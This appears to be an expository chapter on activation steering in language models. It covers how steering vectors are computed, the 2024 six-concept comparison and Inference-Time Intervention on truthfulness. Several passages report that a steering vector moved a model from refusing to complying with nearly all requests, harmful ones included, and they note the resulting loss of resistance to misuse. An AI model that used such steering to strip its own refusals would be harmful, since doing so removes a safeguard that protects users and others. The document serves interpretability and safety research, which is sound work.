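# Which concepts can be reliably elicited from language models through activation steering

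## What activation steering is and what counts as reliable elicitation

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal state while it generates text. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. The vector represents a concept such as truthfulness or humour. Adding it should bring out the concept in the answer, and subtracting it should suppress the concept. The method took its present form in 2023, and researchers have since tried it on sentiment, refusal of harmful requests, flattery, personality traits and many other concepts, with very uneven results. For some concepts, a vector made from a few dozen examples is enough. Others respond only after a long search for settings, and steering for at least one, appropriateness, produced a different behaviour.

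### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so a hundred-token answer takes a hundred runs.

A language model turns each token into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, the model holds one vector per token, called the token's activation at that layer. An activation typically has between 768 and 12,288 entries, according to *Week 2*, a set of Northeastern University course notes on steering. Nobody assigned meanings to these entries, which are a by-product of training the model to predict text, so finding a concept among them takes work.

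Layers in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, add to the activation instead of replacing it. If $x_l$ is a token's activation on its way into layer $l$, then, slightly simplified,

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l)$$

where $f_l$ covers the layer's two operations: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The running total is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final token's total into next-token probabilities.

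This is convenient for steering because a vector added at layer 15 is still part of the sum at the final layer. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) therefore write the steered final state as the original activation, plus the added vector, plus a remainder for any other changes the intervention causes in later layers. Nobody controls that remainder directly, which is one reason steering needs experiments as well as arithmetic.

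### Collecting examples and recording activations

Similar methods predate activation steering. By 2016, image generation researchers could add a smile to a face by shifting the model's internal variables along one direction. The Plug-and-Play Language Model of 2020 used a separate classifier to shift a text model's activations. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found steering vectors for text by numerical optimisation, running a new search for each vector.

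In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made steering vectors without the optimisation step. They ran two prompts, "Love" and "Hate", through a model, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. When they added the difference to the model's activations, it continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult. In the small model GPT-2-XL, adding a similar vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

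A single pair gives a noisy direction, though, because "Love" and "Hate" also differ in spelling, frequency and the phrases they usually occur in, and the subtraction keeps these differences along with the difference in sentiment. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of varied pairs instead, so that accidental differences would largely average out. Most later work does something similar. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2024) took 512 labelled examples per concept, half with the concept and half without, and used three quarters of them to compute the direction. Its comparison of several concepts is the starting point for much of what follows.

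Researchers also have to choose which tokens to record. Von Rütte and colleagues used up to the first 16 tokens of the model's reply, but noted that the choice should ideally depend on the concept, because a refusal shows in the opening words ("Sorry, I cannot") and a joke may not. Others use only the last token or average over the whole reply.

### Three ways to compute a direction

Write $h_i$ for the recorded activation of example $i$, $P$ for the examples with the concept and $N$ for those without it. The simplest direction is the difference-in-means:

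$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} h_i$$

Suppose activations had only two entries. If the examples with the concept average $(3, 1)$ and those without it average $(1, 1)$, then $v = (2, 0)$. The concept shows up in the first entry, and the two groups have the same average in the second.

A mathematical argument supports this choice. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) summarises a proof by Singh and colleagues that, among a broad class of transformations that make the two groups' averages coincide, adding $v$ to the activations of every example without the concept changes those activations least. This guarantee concerns averages of activations and does not extend to what the model then writes.

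Some concepts, such as the fantasy genre, have no obvious opposite to subtract. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues, 2023) addresses this problem for story genres. Using the average activation of fantasy stories on its own fails because activations for all text share a large offset from zero. The five words closest to the raw average were the same for fantasy, science fiction and sports, and included "unthinkable" and "enormous". After Jorgensen and colleagues subtracted the average activation over general training text, the words nearest the fantasy vector became "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

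The second common source of a direction is a probe, a simple classifier that someone trains on the activations to tell whether the concept is present. Logistic regression estimates that probability as

$$p(\text{concept} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w \cdot h$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the output is close to 1 on $P$ and close to 0 on $N$. The steering vector is then simply $v = w$.

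A probe's weights and the difference-in-means can point in noticeably different directions. Training a probe minimises classification error, so an entry that separates the groups cleanly gets a large weight even if the averages differ only a little there, while an entry with a big but noisy difference gets a small one. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared the two on truthfulness in LLaMA-7B, using a score that combines how often answers are true and how often they are informative. The model scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe weights and 42.3% with the difference-in-means. Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction, so a difference in vector length doesn't explain the gap, but the comparison covers only one concept in one model.

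The third method is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. In the version von Rütte and colleagues used, one takes random pairs of examples, computes the difference $d_j$ within each pair, and looks for the vector of length 1 that captures the most variation:

$$v = \underset{\|u\| = 1}{\arg\max} \; \sum_j (u \cdot d_j)^2$$

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) made this approach popular in *Representation Engineering*. They first prompted the model to consider how much of the concept a given text contained. The approach needs no labels, but the calculation returns whatever varies most across the examples. If they differ more in length or topic than in humour, the result will track length or topic. The sign of the direction is also arbitrary, so somebody has to check which end corresponds to more humour.

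In newer work, some researchers take vectors from sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Others train the vector itself until the steered model produces the desired text.

### Adding the vector

During generation, the steered model adds the vector at one or more chosen layers:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. In the two-entry example, an activation of $(1, 2)$ steered at strength 1 becomes $(1, 2) + (2, 0) = (3, 2)$.

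That makes the activation longer, from $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ to $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.61$. Von Rütte and colleagues found it important to restore the original length, which adds a second step:

$$h^* = h + \alpha v, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = \frac{\|h\|}{\|h^*\|}\, h^*$$

Here the factor is about 0.62 and the result is about $(1.86, 1.24)$. The second entry drops from 2 to 1.24, although the steering vector is zero there. Because the length is fixed, increasing the concept's component shrinks the rest of the activation. At strength 10, the same calculation gives roughly $(2.23, 0.21)$, which leaves only about a tenth of the original second entry.

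Plain addition has the same problem, because transformers normalise the residual stream before using it, so a large enough added vector dominates the result. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the strength $\alpha$ grows without limit, the next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt. They also analysed small strengths in a simplified model and found that the loss in general prediction accuracy grows roughly with the square of $\alpha$. In experiments on eleven language models, this loss followed the same U-shaped curve around zero and flattened out at extreme strengths.

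Researchers usually choose the layer by experiment. Middle layers tend to work best, but the wedding vector of Turner and colleagues was most effective at layer 6 of a 48-layer model. Von Rütte and colleagues ranked layers by how accurately a probe recognised the concept in each, and steered the top 8, 16, 24 or 32. Li and colleagues steered 48 individual attention heads, the parallel sub-units of the attention operation, rather than whole layers.

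Steering strengths have no common unit, which makes papers hard to compare. Turner and colleagues mostly stayed below 15. Von Rütte and colleagues searched from −128 to 128 on Llama 2 and from −512 to 512 on Mistral. Li and colleagues measured strength in standard deviations of the activations. A strength of 15 therefore means little unless the paper also gives the vector's length and the layers it is added to.

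### Why a direction should work at all

The usual justification for steering is the linear representation hypothesis, the view that a model represents concepts as directions in activation space. Its best-known illustration uses word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector encoded gender.

If the hypothesis holds for a concept with direction $d$, then $h \cdot d$ measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of $d$ raises that measure by the same amount whatever else the activation contains. Later layers that rely on the measure should then produce text as though the concept had been in the input. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates a formal definition from Park and colleagues, under which a direction represents a concept only if moving the model's state along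 it makes the concept more probable in the output. Under this definition, the hypothesis already includes the claim that steering works, and the remaining question is which concepts it holds for.

The same arithmetic predicts side effects. If a second concept has direction $(0.71, 0.71)$, it is partly aligned with the steering vector $(2, 0)$, so moving the activation from $(1, 2)$ to $(3, 2)$ also raises that concept's measure from about 2.1 to 3.5. The measure stays the same only for concepts whose directions are at right angles to the steering vector.

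Researchers disagree about how far to trust the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, count 447 new papers using the term in 2025, a large share of which assume the hypothesis to justify their methods. They argue that it is testable only for a specified model, layer, concept and dataset. Known counterexamples include days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They also distinguish whether a probe can read a concept from the activations from whether the model's later computation uses that direction, which is what steering depends on. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, concede that it is "unclear precisely why" steering methods work.

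### Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

The alternatives to steering are to ask for the concept in the prompt or to fine-tune the model, which means training it further so that its weights change. Prompting needs no access to the model's internals, but its strength can't be adjusted continuously, as steering's can. Fine-tuning takes more data and computation and is harder to undo. Steering adds almost no computation when the model runs, and Li and colleagues point out that a constant shift like theirs amounts to editing one of the constants already in the network. However, steering often gives weaker results than prompting. With the same small set of truthfulness questions, Li and colleagues got 43.5% from steering, 36.1% from fine-tuning and 49.5% from putting worked examples in the prompt; adding steering to those examples gave 51.4%. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang,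 Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Every steering method that expressed concepts more strongly than a good prompt also did more damage elsewhere. On the smaller model, prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered relevance to the question by 0.11. Difference-in-means raised the concept score by 0.31 and lowered relevance by 0.27. The method with the largest gain, a trained vector whose strength varies from token to token, raised the concept score by 1.31 and lowered relevance by 0.48.

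### What reliable elicitation requires

Von Rütte and colleagues steered every concept they tried, but "each of them required separate attention". If enough searching can make almost any concept appear somewhere, we learn little about a concept from the fact that steering can elicit it. Reliability is the more useful standard, and it has four requirements.

The first requirement for reliable elicitation is that the text the model writes expresses the intended concept rather than a related one. A probe detecting the concept in the steered activations is not sufficient evidence of this, nor is a higher probability for a few related words. Judging whether free text expresses the concept is a separate problem, because the result depends on the scorer.

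The intended effect also has to appear on nearly every input, which an average can't show. If steering makes 60 of 100 answers more humorous and 30 less humorous, the average can still rise, but someone using the vector on a single question has about a 30% chance of getting the opposite of what they wanted. Inputs on which steering has the opposite effect are called anti-steerable.

Reliable steering must keep the text usable and leave other behaviour unchanged. Fluency is the easiest part to measure, and von Rütte and colleagues include it in their main score, the perplexity-normalised effect size, which divides the change in a concept's frequency by the loss of fluency. But a steered model can write fluently and still ignore the question, get facts wrong or comply with a request it would have refused without steering. Yang and colleagues therefore also test knowledge, mathematics, social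 bias and resistance to misuse.

Finally, the settings should carry over between models and prompts. If a concept needs a new search over layers, strengths and extraction methods in every model, only people with the time and test data for that search can elicit it through steering. The theory gives some reason for pessimism. In the analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the strength at which a given word's probability peaks shifts from one prompt to the next, so even within one model no single strength is best for every prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark covering several levels of behaviour, treats systematic and predictable control as an open question.

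These demands conflict. Stronger steering makes the concept more visible but the text worse. Careful tuning can produce both a visible concept and good text, but only with settings that don't carry over to other cases. A published success may therefore meet two or three of the demands and leave the rest untested.

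## The 2024 comparison of six concepts

Before 2024, most research on steering dealt with truthfulness, partly because TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, already included true and false answers. Researchers could therefore make and test a steering vector without labelling any text. In a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024, von Rütte and colleagues used the same methods and score to compare truthfulness with humour, creativity, quality, appropriateness and compliance. They concluded that truthfulness is fairly easy to steer, that humour takes extensive tuning, and that appropriateness is impossible to elicit because its vector controlled compliance instead. Their detailed results are less clear-cut, and truthfulness came third of the six by their own score.

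### Models, examples and settings

Von Rütte and colleagues steered two small models from 2023, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used a base version of each, trained only to predict text, and an assistant version with further training. The assistant versions, Llama-2-chat and Mistral-instruct, both learned from example conversations, and Llama-2-chat then also learned from human ratings of its answers.

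For humour, creativity and quality, the 512 labelled examples per concept came from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with human-rated replies. The researchers used the highest-rated and lowest-rated replies so that the vectors would come from clear cases. For truthfulness, they paired a true and a false answer to the same TruthfulQA question. For appropriateness, they had Mistral-instruct write both a compliant and a refusing reply to harmful and harmless requests.

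Compliance had no examples of its own, so the researchers reused the appropriateness vectors. They counted how often the steered model complied and how often it was right to do so. The study therefore scored six concepts using five sets of vectors.

The comparison extracted each vector in three ways (difference-in-means, the weights of a logistic regression probe, and principal component analysis) and steered the best 8, 16, 24 or 32 layers at 31 strengths. That makes 3 × 4 × 31 = 372 settings for every concept and model. With 64 test prompts per setting, each model wrote almost 24,000 answers per concept.

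The study adds the vector at a different point in the model than the standard recipe does. Its code, *concept guidance* (von Rütte, 2024), scales each layer's vector to length 1 and adds it to the normalised copy of the activation that the layer's attention operation reads. The vector therefore affects the residual stream only through attention's output. This may be one reason why steering eight layers was rarely enough. Of the 24 best settings, one per concept and model, two use eight layers, twelve use 16, ten use 24, and none uses all 32.

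### The perplexity-normalised effect size

The perplexity-normalised effect size (PNES) divides the change in a concept by the loss of fluency, so a steering strength that produces the concept but makes the output near-gibberish doesn't score highly.

Let $p(\alpha)$ be the share of answers that show the concept at steering strength $\alpha$. The effect of steering is the change from the unsteered model:

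$$\Delta p(\alpha) = p(\alpha) - p(0)$$

The damage is the rise in perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 5 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Dividing the effect by the relative rise in perplexity gives the perplexity-normalised effect at one strength, and the PNES is the distance between its highest and lowest values:

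$$\text{PNE}(\alpha) = \frac{\Delta p(\alpha)}{\text{PPL}(\alpha)/\text{PPL}(0)}, \qquad \text{PNES} = \max_\alpha \text{PNE}(\alpha) - \min_\alpha \text{PNE}(\alpha)$$

Suppose an unsteered model gives humorous answers 30% of the time and has a perplexity of 5. Steering it at four strengths might produce these (invented) numbers:

| Strength | Humorous answers | Change | Perplexity | Relative perplexity | PNE |
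|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −16 | 5% | −0.25 | 12.2 | 2.44 | −0.10 |
| −8 | 10% | −0.20 | 6.25 | 1.25 | −0.16 |
| 0 | 30% | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 80% | +0.50 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 90% | +0.60 | 12.2 | 2.44 | 0.25 |

The PNES is 0.40 − (−0.16) = 0.56. Strength 16 produces more humour than strength 8 but scores lower, because perplexity has more than doubled.

This direct calculation depends on two single points, and at high strengths, where the text is breaking down, the points are noisy. The researchers therefore fitted a curve to all the strengths, which took two assumptions. One is that the effect follows a hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(b\alpha)$. It grows in proportion to strength at first and then levels off, as it has to, because a share can't go above 100% or below zero. The other assumption is that the logarithm of perplexity grows with the square of strength, so that $\text{PPL}(\alpha)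 = \text{PPL}(0)\,e^{c\alpha^2}$. The example obeys this rule: doubling the strength from 8 to 16 raises relative perplexity from 1.25 to $1.25^4 \approx 2.44$. Together, the assumptions give

$$\text{PNE}(\alpha) \approx \frac{\tanh(b\alpha) + d}{e^{c\alpha^2}}$$

Here $b$ is how quickly the concept responds, $c$ is how quickly fluency declines, and $d$ allows for steering that works better in one direction than the other. Von Rütte's code first estimates $c$, using only strengths at which perplexity is below 2,000, and then estimates $b$ and $d$. The PNES is the difference between the peak and the trough of the fitted curve.

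For a vector with a modest effect, $\tanh(b\alpha)$ is close to $b\alpha$. If $d$ is also zero, the curve peaks at $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{2c}$, and

$$\text{PNES} \approx \frac{2b}{\sqrt{2ec}} \approx 0.86\,\frac{b}{\sqrt{c}}$$

Doubling the length of the vector doubles $b$ and quadruples $c$, so the score stays the same. This is the main advantage of PNES, since steering strengths have no common unit across models. The formula also implies that a weak vector gets its score at the peak, where steering has raised perplexity to $e^{1/2} \approx 1.65$ times its unsteered level.

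A vector that can suppress humour but never add any can still get a high PNES, because the score measures both elicitation and suppression. The curve also fits some settings very badly. Von Rütte and colleagues report that it explains from about 1% to 99% of the variation, depending on the setting.

The researchers computed perplexity from how well the steered model predicts 128 fixed OpenAssistant replies with high quality ratings, not from the steered answers themselves. A model steered toward humour should assign lower probability to sober, informative replies even if its own jokes are fluent, so PNES probably penalises changes of style more than it should. PNES may also favour quality, because in the released code the 128 replies come from the same pool as the examples for the quality vector.

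### Results for each concept

The full results follow, with the concepts in order of their average. Each figure is the best PNES among the four layer counts.

| Model and method | Compliance | Quality | Truthfulness | Humour | Appropriateness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat, difference-in-means | 0.136 | 0.300 | 0.251 | 0.333 | 0.088 | 0.210 |
| Llama-2-chat, logistic regression | 0.518 | 0.217 | 0.177 | 0.346 | 0.084 | 0.232 |
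| Llama-2-chat, principal components | 0.401 | 0.061 | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.192 | 0.031 |
| Llama 2 base, difference-in-means | 0.692 | 0.313 | 0.328 | 0.201 | 0.078 | 0.067 |
| Llama 2 base, logistic regression | 0.100 | 0.266 | 0.366 | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.095 |
| Llama 2 base, principal components | 0.433 | 0.298 | 0.042 | 0.107 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| Mistral-instruct, difference-in-means | 0.321 | 0.321 | 0.335 | 0.250 | 0.122 | 0.170 |
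| Mistral-instruct, logistic regression | 0.126 | 0.193 | 0.386 | 0.190 | 0.114 | 0.109 |
| Mistral-instruct, principal components | 0.332 | 0.076 | 0.099 | 0.012 | 0.200 | 0.044 |
| Mistral base, difference-in-means | 0.904 | 0.535 | 0.427 | 0.309 | 0.193 | 0.069 |
| Mistral base, logistic regression | 0.165 | 0.192 | 0.408 | 0.153 | 0.242 | 0.062 |
| Mistral base, principal components | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.044 | 0.170 | 0.414 | 0.022 |
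| Mean | 0.427 | 0.273 | 0.245 | 0.187 | 0.156 | 0.094 |

The best compliance setting moved the Mistral base model from complying with no requests to complying with 98% of them, while perplexity stayed below 10. Under the same limit, the best settings covered ranges of 22% to 78% for truthfulness, 26% to 84% for humour, and 24% to 53% for creativity. The fitted curve seems to overshoot for compliance, so the PNES of 1.000 is probably slightly too high. A score of 1.000 would mean that the model went from never complying to always complying with no loss of fluency.

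Changes in compliance could explain why appropriateness scores varied more than one would expect for a concept that is impossible to elicit. At its best setting, also in the Mistral base model, steering moved the share of appropriate answers between 30% and 73%. The same vector, at the same strengths, took compliance from 0% to 98%. If about 70% of the test prompts called for compliance, a model that complied with everything would score around 70% on appropriateness and one that refused everything around 30%, even if steering did not improve its judgement about which requests to refuse.

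Quality's second place is also somewhat doubtful, because part of it comes from making answers worse. When asked for hobbies similar to needle felting, the unsteered Mistral base model described the craft and started to offer suggestions. It only described the craft when the quality vector was added, and replied that it didn't know what needle felting was when the vector was subtracted. Other samples show an improvement, but a fall in quality counts as much toward PNES as a rise.

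The researchers also tried steering for two concepts at once by adding a weighted sum of the truthfulness and compliance vectors. Beyond a certain point, more of one concept meant less of the other.

### Where truthfulness ranks

Whether truthfulness is the easiest concept to elicit depends on how one summarises the table. The averages below come from the published figures. The last column shows how many of the 48 combinations of model, method and number of layers reached a PNES of at least 0.2, an arbitrary threshold.

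| Concept | Mean PNES | Mean without principal components | Mean of each model's best setting | Combinations at 0.2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.427 | 0.370 | 0.636 | 16 |
| Quality | 0.273 | 0.292 | 0.367 | 16 |
| Truthfulness | 0.245 | 0.335 | 0.358 | 19 |
| Humour | 0.187 | 0.235 | 0.277 | 6 |
| Appropriateness | 0.156 | 0.127 | 0.226 | 4 |
| Creativity | 0.094 | 0.127 | 0.142 | 2 |

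Truthfulness ranks third on the plain average, mainly because principal component analysis failed on it, scoring between 0.04 and 0.10. There is a good case for excluding that method, because answers to TruthfulQA questions probably vary more in topic than in truth. Von Rütte and colleagues also dropped the special prompts that Zou and colleagues had used with principal component analysis, to treat all three methods alike. They recorded 16 tokens per reply because that gave the best detection on average, although principal component analysis did worse with more tokens. Without this method, truthfulness ranks second, at about 0.33 compared with 0.37 for compliance.

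The ranking also changes from model to model. On Mistral-instruct, truthfulness has the highest score of the six concepts (0.386). On Llama-2-chat, its best score is 0.251, lower than those for compliance, humour (0.346) and quality.

The perplexity penalty partly explains even the gap between humour and truthfulness in the average scores. Across the four models' best settings, the share of humorous answers changed by an average of 50.5 percentage points while perplexity stayed below 10, and the share of truthful answers changed by 48.5 points. These effects are about equal, and truthfulness scores higher only when the score deducts more for humour's effect on how well the model predicts ordinary replies.

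The last column of the table best supports the paper's summary. Truthfulness passed the threshold in 19 of 48 combinations and humour in six, so a researcher picking a method and a number of layers at random would have been about three times as likely to get a clear effect on truthfulness as on humour. Steering truthfulness works across a wider range of settings than steering the other concepts, but it doesn't produce a stronger effect.

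"Extensive tuning" may still overstate how hard it is to steer for humour, because the combinations that worked were much the same from model to model. Using difference-in-means in the best 24 layers for every model gives an average PNES of 0.231 for humour, or 84% of what separate tuning for each model achieved. The corresponding figure is 90% for truthfulness but only 57% for compliance. This default was chosen with hindsight from the results, and the steering strength must still be found by search.

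No combination worked for every concept or every model. Logistic regression in 24 layers gave Llama-2-chat its best compliance score, 0.518, but gave the base version 0.072. Difference-in-means in eight layers reached 0.904 for compliance on the Mistral base model but 0.042 on Llama-2-chat. The researchers wrote that it was "as of yet impossible to predict" whether a given setting would have the desired effect, or any effect.

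### Small samples, judges and datasets

Many of the differences between concepts are small compared with the likely error. With 64 prompts, a share near 50% has a standard error of up to 6 percentage points. Fitting a curve through 31 strengths averages out some of this noise, but the published scores have no error bars. The researchers also chose the best number of layers using the same 64 prompts they used for the score, which inflates all the figures somewhat and the noisiest ones most. On the Mistral base model, the best creativity setting raised the share of creative answers only from 30% to 43%, which could be largely noise. These errors could explain the order of quality and truthfulness, but the gap between compliance and creativity is far too large for them to explain.

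Another language model judged whether each answer showed the concept. For every concept except truthfulness, the judge was the unsteered Mistral base model, prompted with a few labelled examples. Its accuracy on labelled text ranged from 82% for creativity to 99% for compliance. If a judge errs equally often in both directions, the measured change is smaller than the real one. At 82% accuracy, it is only about 64% of the real change, so creativity is probably more steerable than its score suggests. Dividing creativity's mean score by 0.64 gives roughly 0.15, still slightly below appropriateness.

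The scores also differ in what they average. Judging by the variable names in von Rütte's code, the humour and creativity scores average the judge's estimated probability that an answer shows the concept, while the quality score averages yes-or-no verdicts. If so, raising an answer's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 adds 0.1 to the humour total but 1 to the quality total.

More seriously, the published truthfulness scores may measure how informative the answers were. Two judges, both fine-tuned versions of Mistral, rate each answer for truth and for informativeness. In the released code, the function that averages their ratings stores the informativeness average under the name "truth" and the truth average under "info", and the script that computes PNES then reads "truth". The swap could be a mistake, or it could correct for judges whose names were the wrong way round. Even if it is a mistake,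 the published figures may come from a different version of the code.

With only one dataset per concept, it is also hard to tell whether a result reflects the concept or the examples used for it. The truthfulness and compliance examples contrast two replies to the same prompt, so differences in subject matter largely cancel out. The humour and creativity examples contrast replies to different prompts. Funny replies often answer a request for a joke and unfunny ones a technical question, so a humour vector can easily pick up the topic as well. With better-matched examples, humour might have looked easy to elicit. However, the quality examples were also unmatched and quality still came second, which is evidence against this explanation.

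### Detectability and steerability

Li and colleagues had used probe accuracy to decide where in the model to steer for truthfulness. This assumes that a direction which detects a concept more accurately will also steer it better. If this assumption held in general, researchers could skip most of the search, because training a probe takes much less work than generating and judging thousands of answers.

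Von Rütte and colleagues compared detection accuracy with PNES across all their methods and concepts. Better detection clearly correlated with better steering only for truthfulness. For the other concepts, the correlation was very weak or absent.

Even the result for truthfulness may reflect the methods more than the concept. Principal component analysis was generally the weakest detector and steered truthfulness worst, which is enough to produce a trend. Logistic regression was generally the best detector but steered truthfulness no better than difference-in-means. Averaged over the four models, the two methods scored 0.334 and 0.335.

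For compliance, the relationship was reversed. Logistic regression classified appropriateness with about 90% accuracy in the later layers of Llama-2-chat, well ahead of the other methods, but its vectors averaged only 0.23 on compliance, compared with 0.54 for principal component analysis. This is probably because complying and refusing replies differ so much in their opening words that this contrast dominates the variation in the examples. Principal component analysis finds that contrast without using the labels, while logistic regression identifies whatever separates appropriate replies from inappropriate ones.

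A model can also represent a distinction without acting on it. In Mistral-instruct, a probe classified appropriateness with about 85% accuracy, nearly as well as in Llama-2-chat. But Mistral-instruct complied with 89.1% of the test prompts, including harmful ones, while Llama-2-chat complied with 48.4%.

Truthfulness and quality became easier to detect after assistant training but harder to steer, which suggests that detectability doesn't determine steerability. Von Rütte and colleagues report that truthfulness, appropriateness and quality were more detectable in the assistant versions than in the base versions, while humour and creativity stayed about the same. The best truthfulness score fell from 0.366 to 0.251 in Llama 2 and from 0.427 to 0.386 in Mistral, and quality fell in both models as well. Creativity rose from 0.095 to 0.232 in Llama 2 and from 0.069 to 0.170 in Mistral, though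 its detectability had barely changed. The comparison is imperfect because the released code cuts off a base model's answer at the first line break, which leaves little room for creativity. That could explain creativity's low scores in the base models, but it doesn't obviously explain why truthfulness became harder to steer.

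## Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness has the longest record of any concept in activation steering, partly because a single benchmark supplied both the examples and a way to score the results. In the 2024 comparison of six concepts, it worked in more combinations of method and layers than any other concept.

### TruthfulQA

For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions about popular misconceptions, in 38 categories that include health, law and finance. One question is about what scholars used to think about the shape of the Earth. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst, possibly because larger models learn their training text more closely, including its misconceptions.

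Steering suits this kind of error because the training text probably also contains the right answers to most of these questions. A vector might therefore bring them out without teaching the model anything new.

TruthfulQA also made the experiments easier to evaluate. Each question has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers, along with a best answer supported by a trusted online source. People who check the source will mostly agree on which answers are true, while agreement is much harder to reach for jokes or creative writing. This agreement also makes it easier to train an automatic judge. *TruthfulQA* (2021) included a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on human verdicts, which matched people's judgements of truth 90–96% of the time.

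### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues used the TruthfulQA benchmark in 2023 for Inference-Time Intervention, the method that made truthfulness the standard example of successful steering. They paired every question with each of its reference answers and ran the resulting 5,918 pairs through the base model LLaMA-7B. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of each pair and trained one probe per head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best one, for a head in layer 14, reached 83.3% accuracy.

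Probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's own answers. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model contains information about truth that it doesn't use when generating text. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because random guessing would give a probe about 50% accuracy, while open-ended answers have no such baseline.

They then steered only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. Let $\theta_l^h$ be the difference-in-means direction in head $h$ of layer $l$, and $\sigma_l^h$ the standard deviation of that head's activations along this direction. Leaving out the feed-forward network, the steered layer computes

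$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_h Q_l^h\left(a_l^h + \alpha\,\sigma_l^h\,\theta_l^h\right)$$

where $a_l^h$ is the head's ordinary output and $Q_l^h$ converts it into a vector of the residual stream's size. For all other heads, $\theta_l^h$ is zero. Li and colleagues settled on a strength of 15, which moves each selected head by 15 standard deviations at every token, far outside the range that ordinary text produces.

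Steering only the 48 selected heads worked better than steering every head, scoring 42.3% rather than 35.4% on the measure that combines truth and informativeness. Li and colleagues also tried selecting individual entries from all the heads together. This version produced the highest share of true answers, 55.3%, but its combined score was only 39.2% because many of the answers no longer contained any information.

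Steering for truthfulness goes wrong mainly by making models less informative. A model that always answers "I have no comment" never states a falsehood, and Li and colleagues found that this reply became more common as they increased the steering strength. In Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained on conversations, steering raised the share of true answers from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the combined score for truth and informativeness rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the combined score by the share of true answers implies that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%. In Alpaca, another instruction-trained version, the combined score doubled from 32.5% to 65.1% with almost no loss of informativeness.

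The multiple-choice results were much weaker. In this version of the test, the model doesn't write an answer. The researchers check whether it assigns the highest probability to the true reference answer. When they used 5% of the questions to find the steering direction, steering raised the share of true written answers from 31.6% to 49.1%, but multiple-choice accuracy only rose from 25.7% to 25.9%. With about half the questions, it reached 28.8%, still below the 32.5% reached with worked examples in the prompt. If steering had made the model better at separating true from false in general, both measures should have risen. Steering may have mostly changed how answers begin. Opening with "No" commits the model to rejecting the misconception, even if its ranking of complete answers stays much the same.

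Li and colleagues' transfer tests count somewhat against that explanation. With the same vectors and settings, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions (real search queries), from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. In all three tests the model chose between given answers, so opening words can't account for the gains. These gains are about as large as the multiple-choice gain on TruthfulQA itself, but much smaller than the gain in written answers.

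Most newer methods for steering safety-related concepts adapt to the input, and few researchers still shift a fixed set of heads by a constant amount. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that set the strength separately for each input, change only some entries of the activation, steer only when the input requires it, or steer only at particular tokens.

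### True statements, correct answers and honest answers

Researchers use "truthfulness" for three things that can come apart:

- **Whether a statement is true.** "Paris is in Australia" is false whoever reads it. A probe may detect this in a model's activations, but steering obviously can't change it.
- **Whether the model answers correctly.** This depends on what the model learned in training as well as on what it writes.
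- **Whether the model is honest.** An honest model gives the answer that it takes to be true, even if that answer is wrong.

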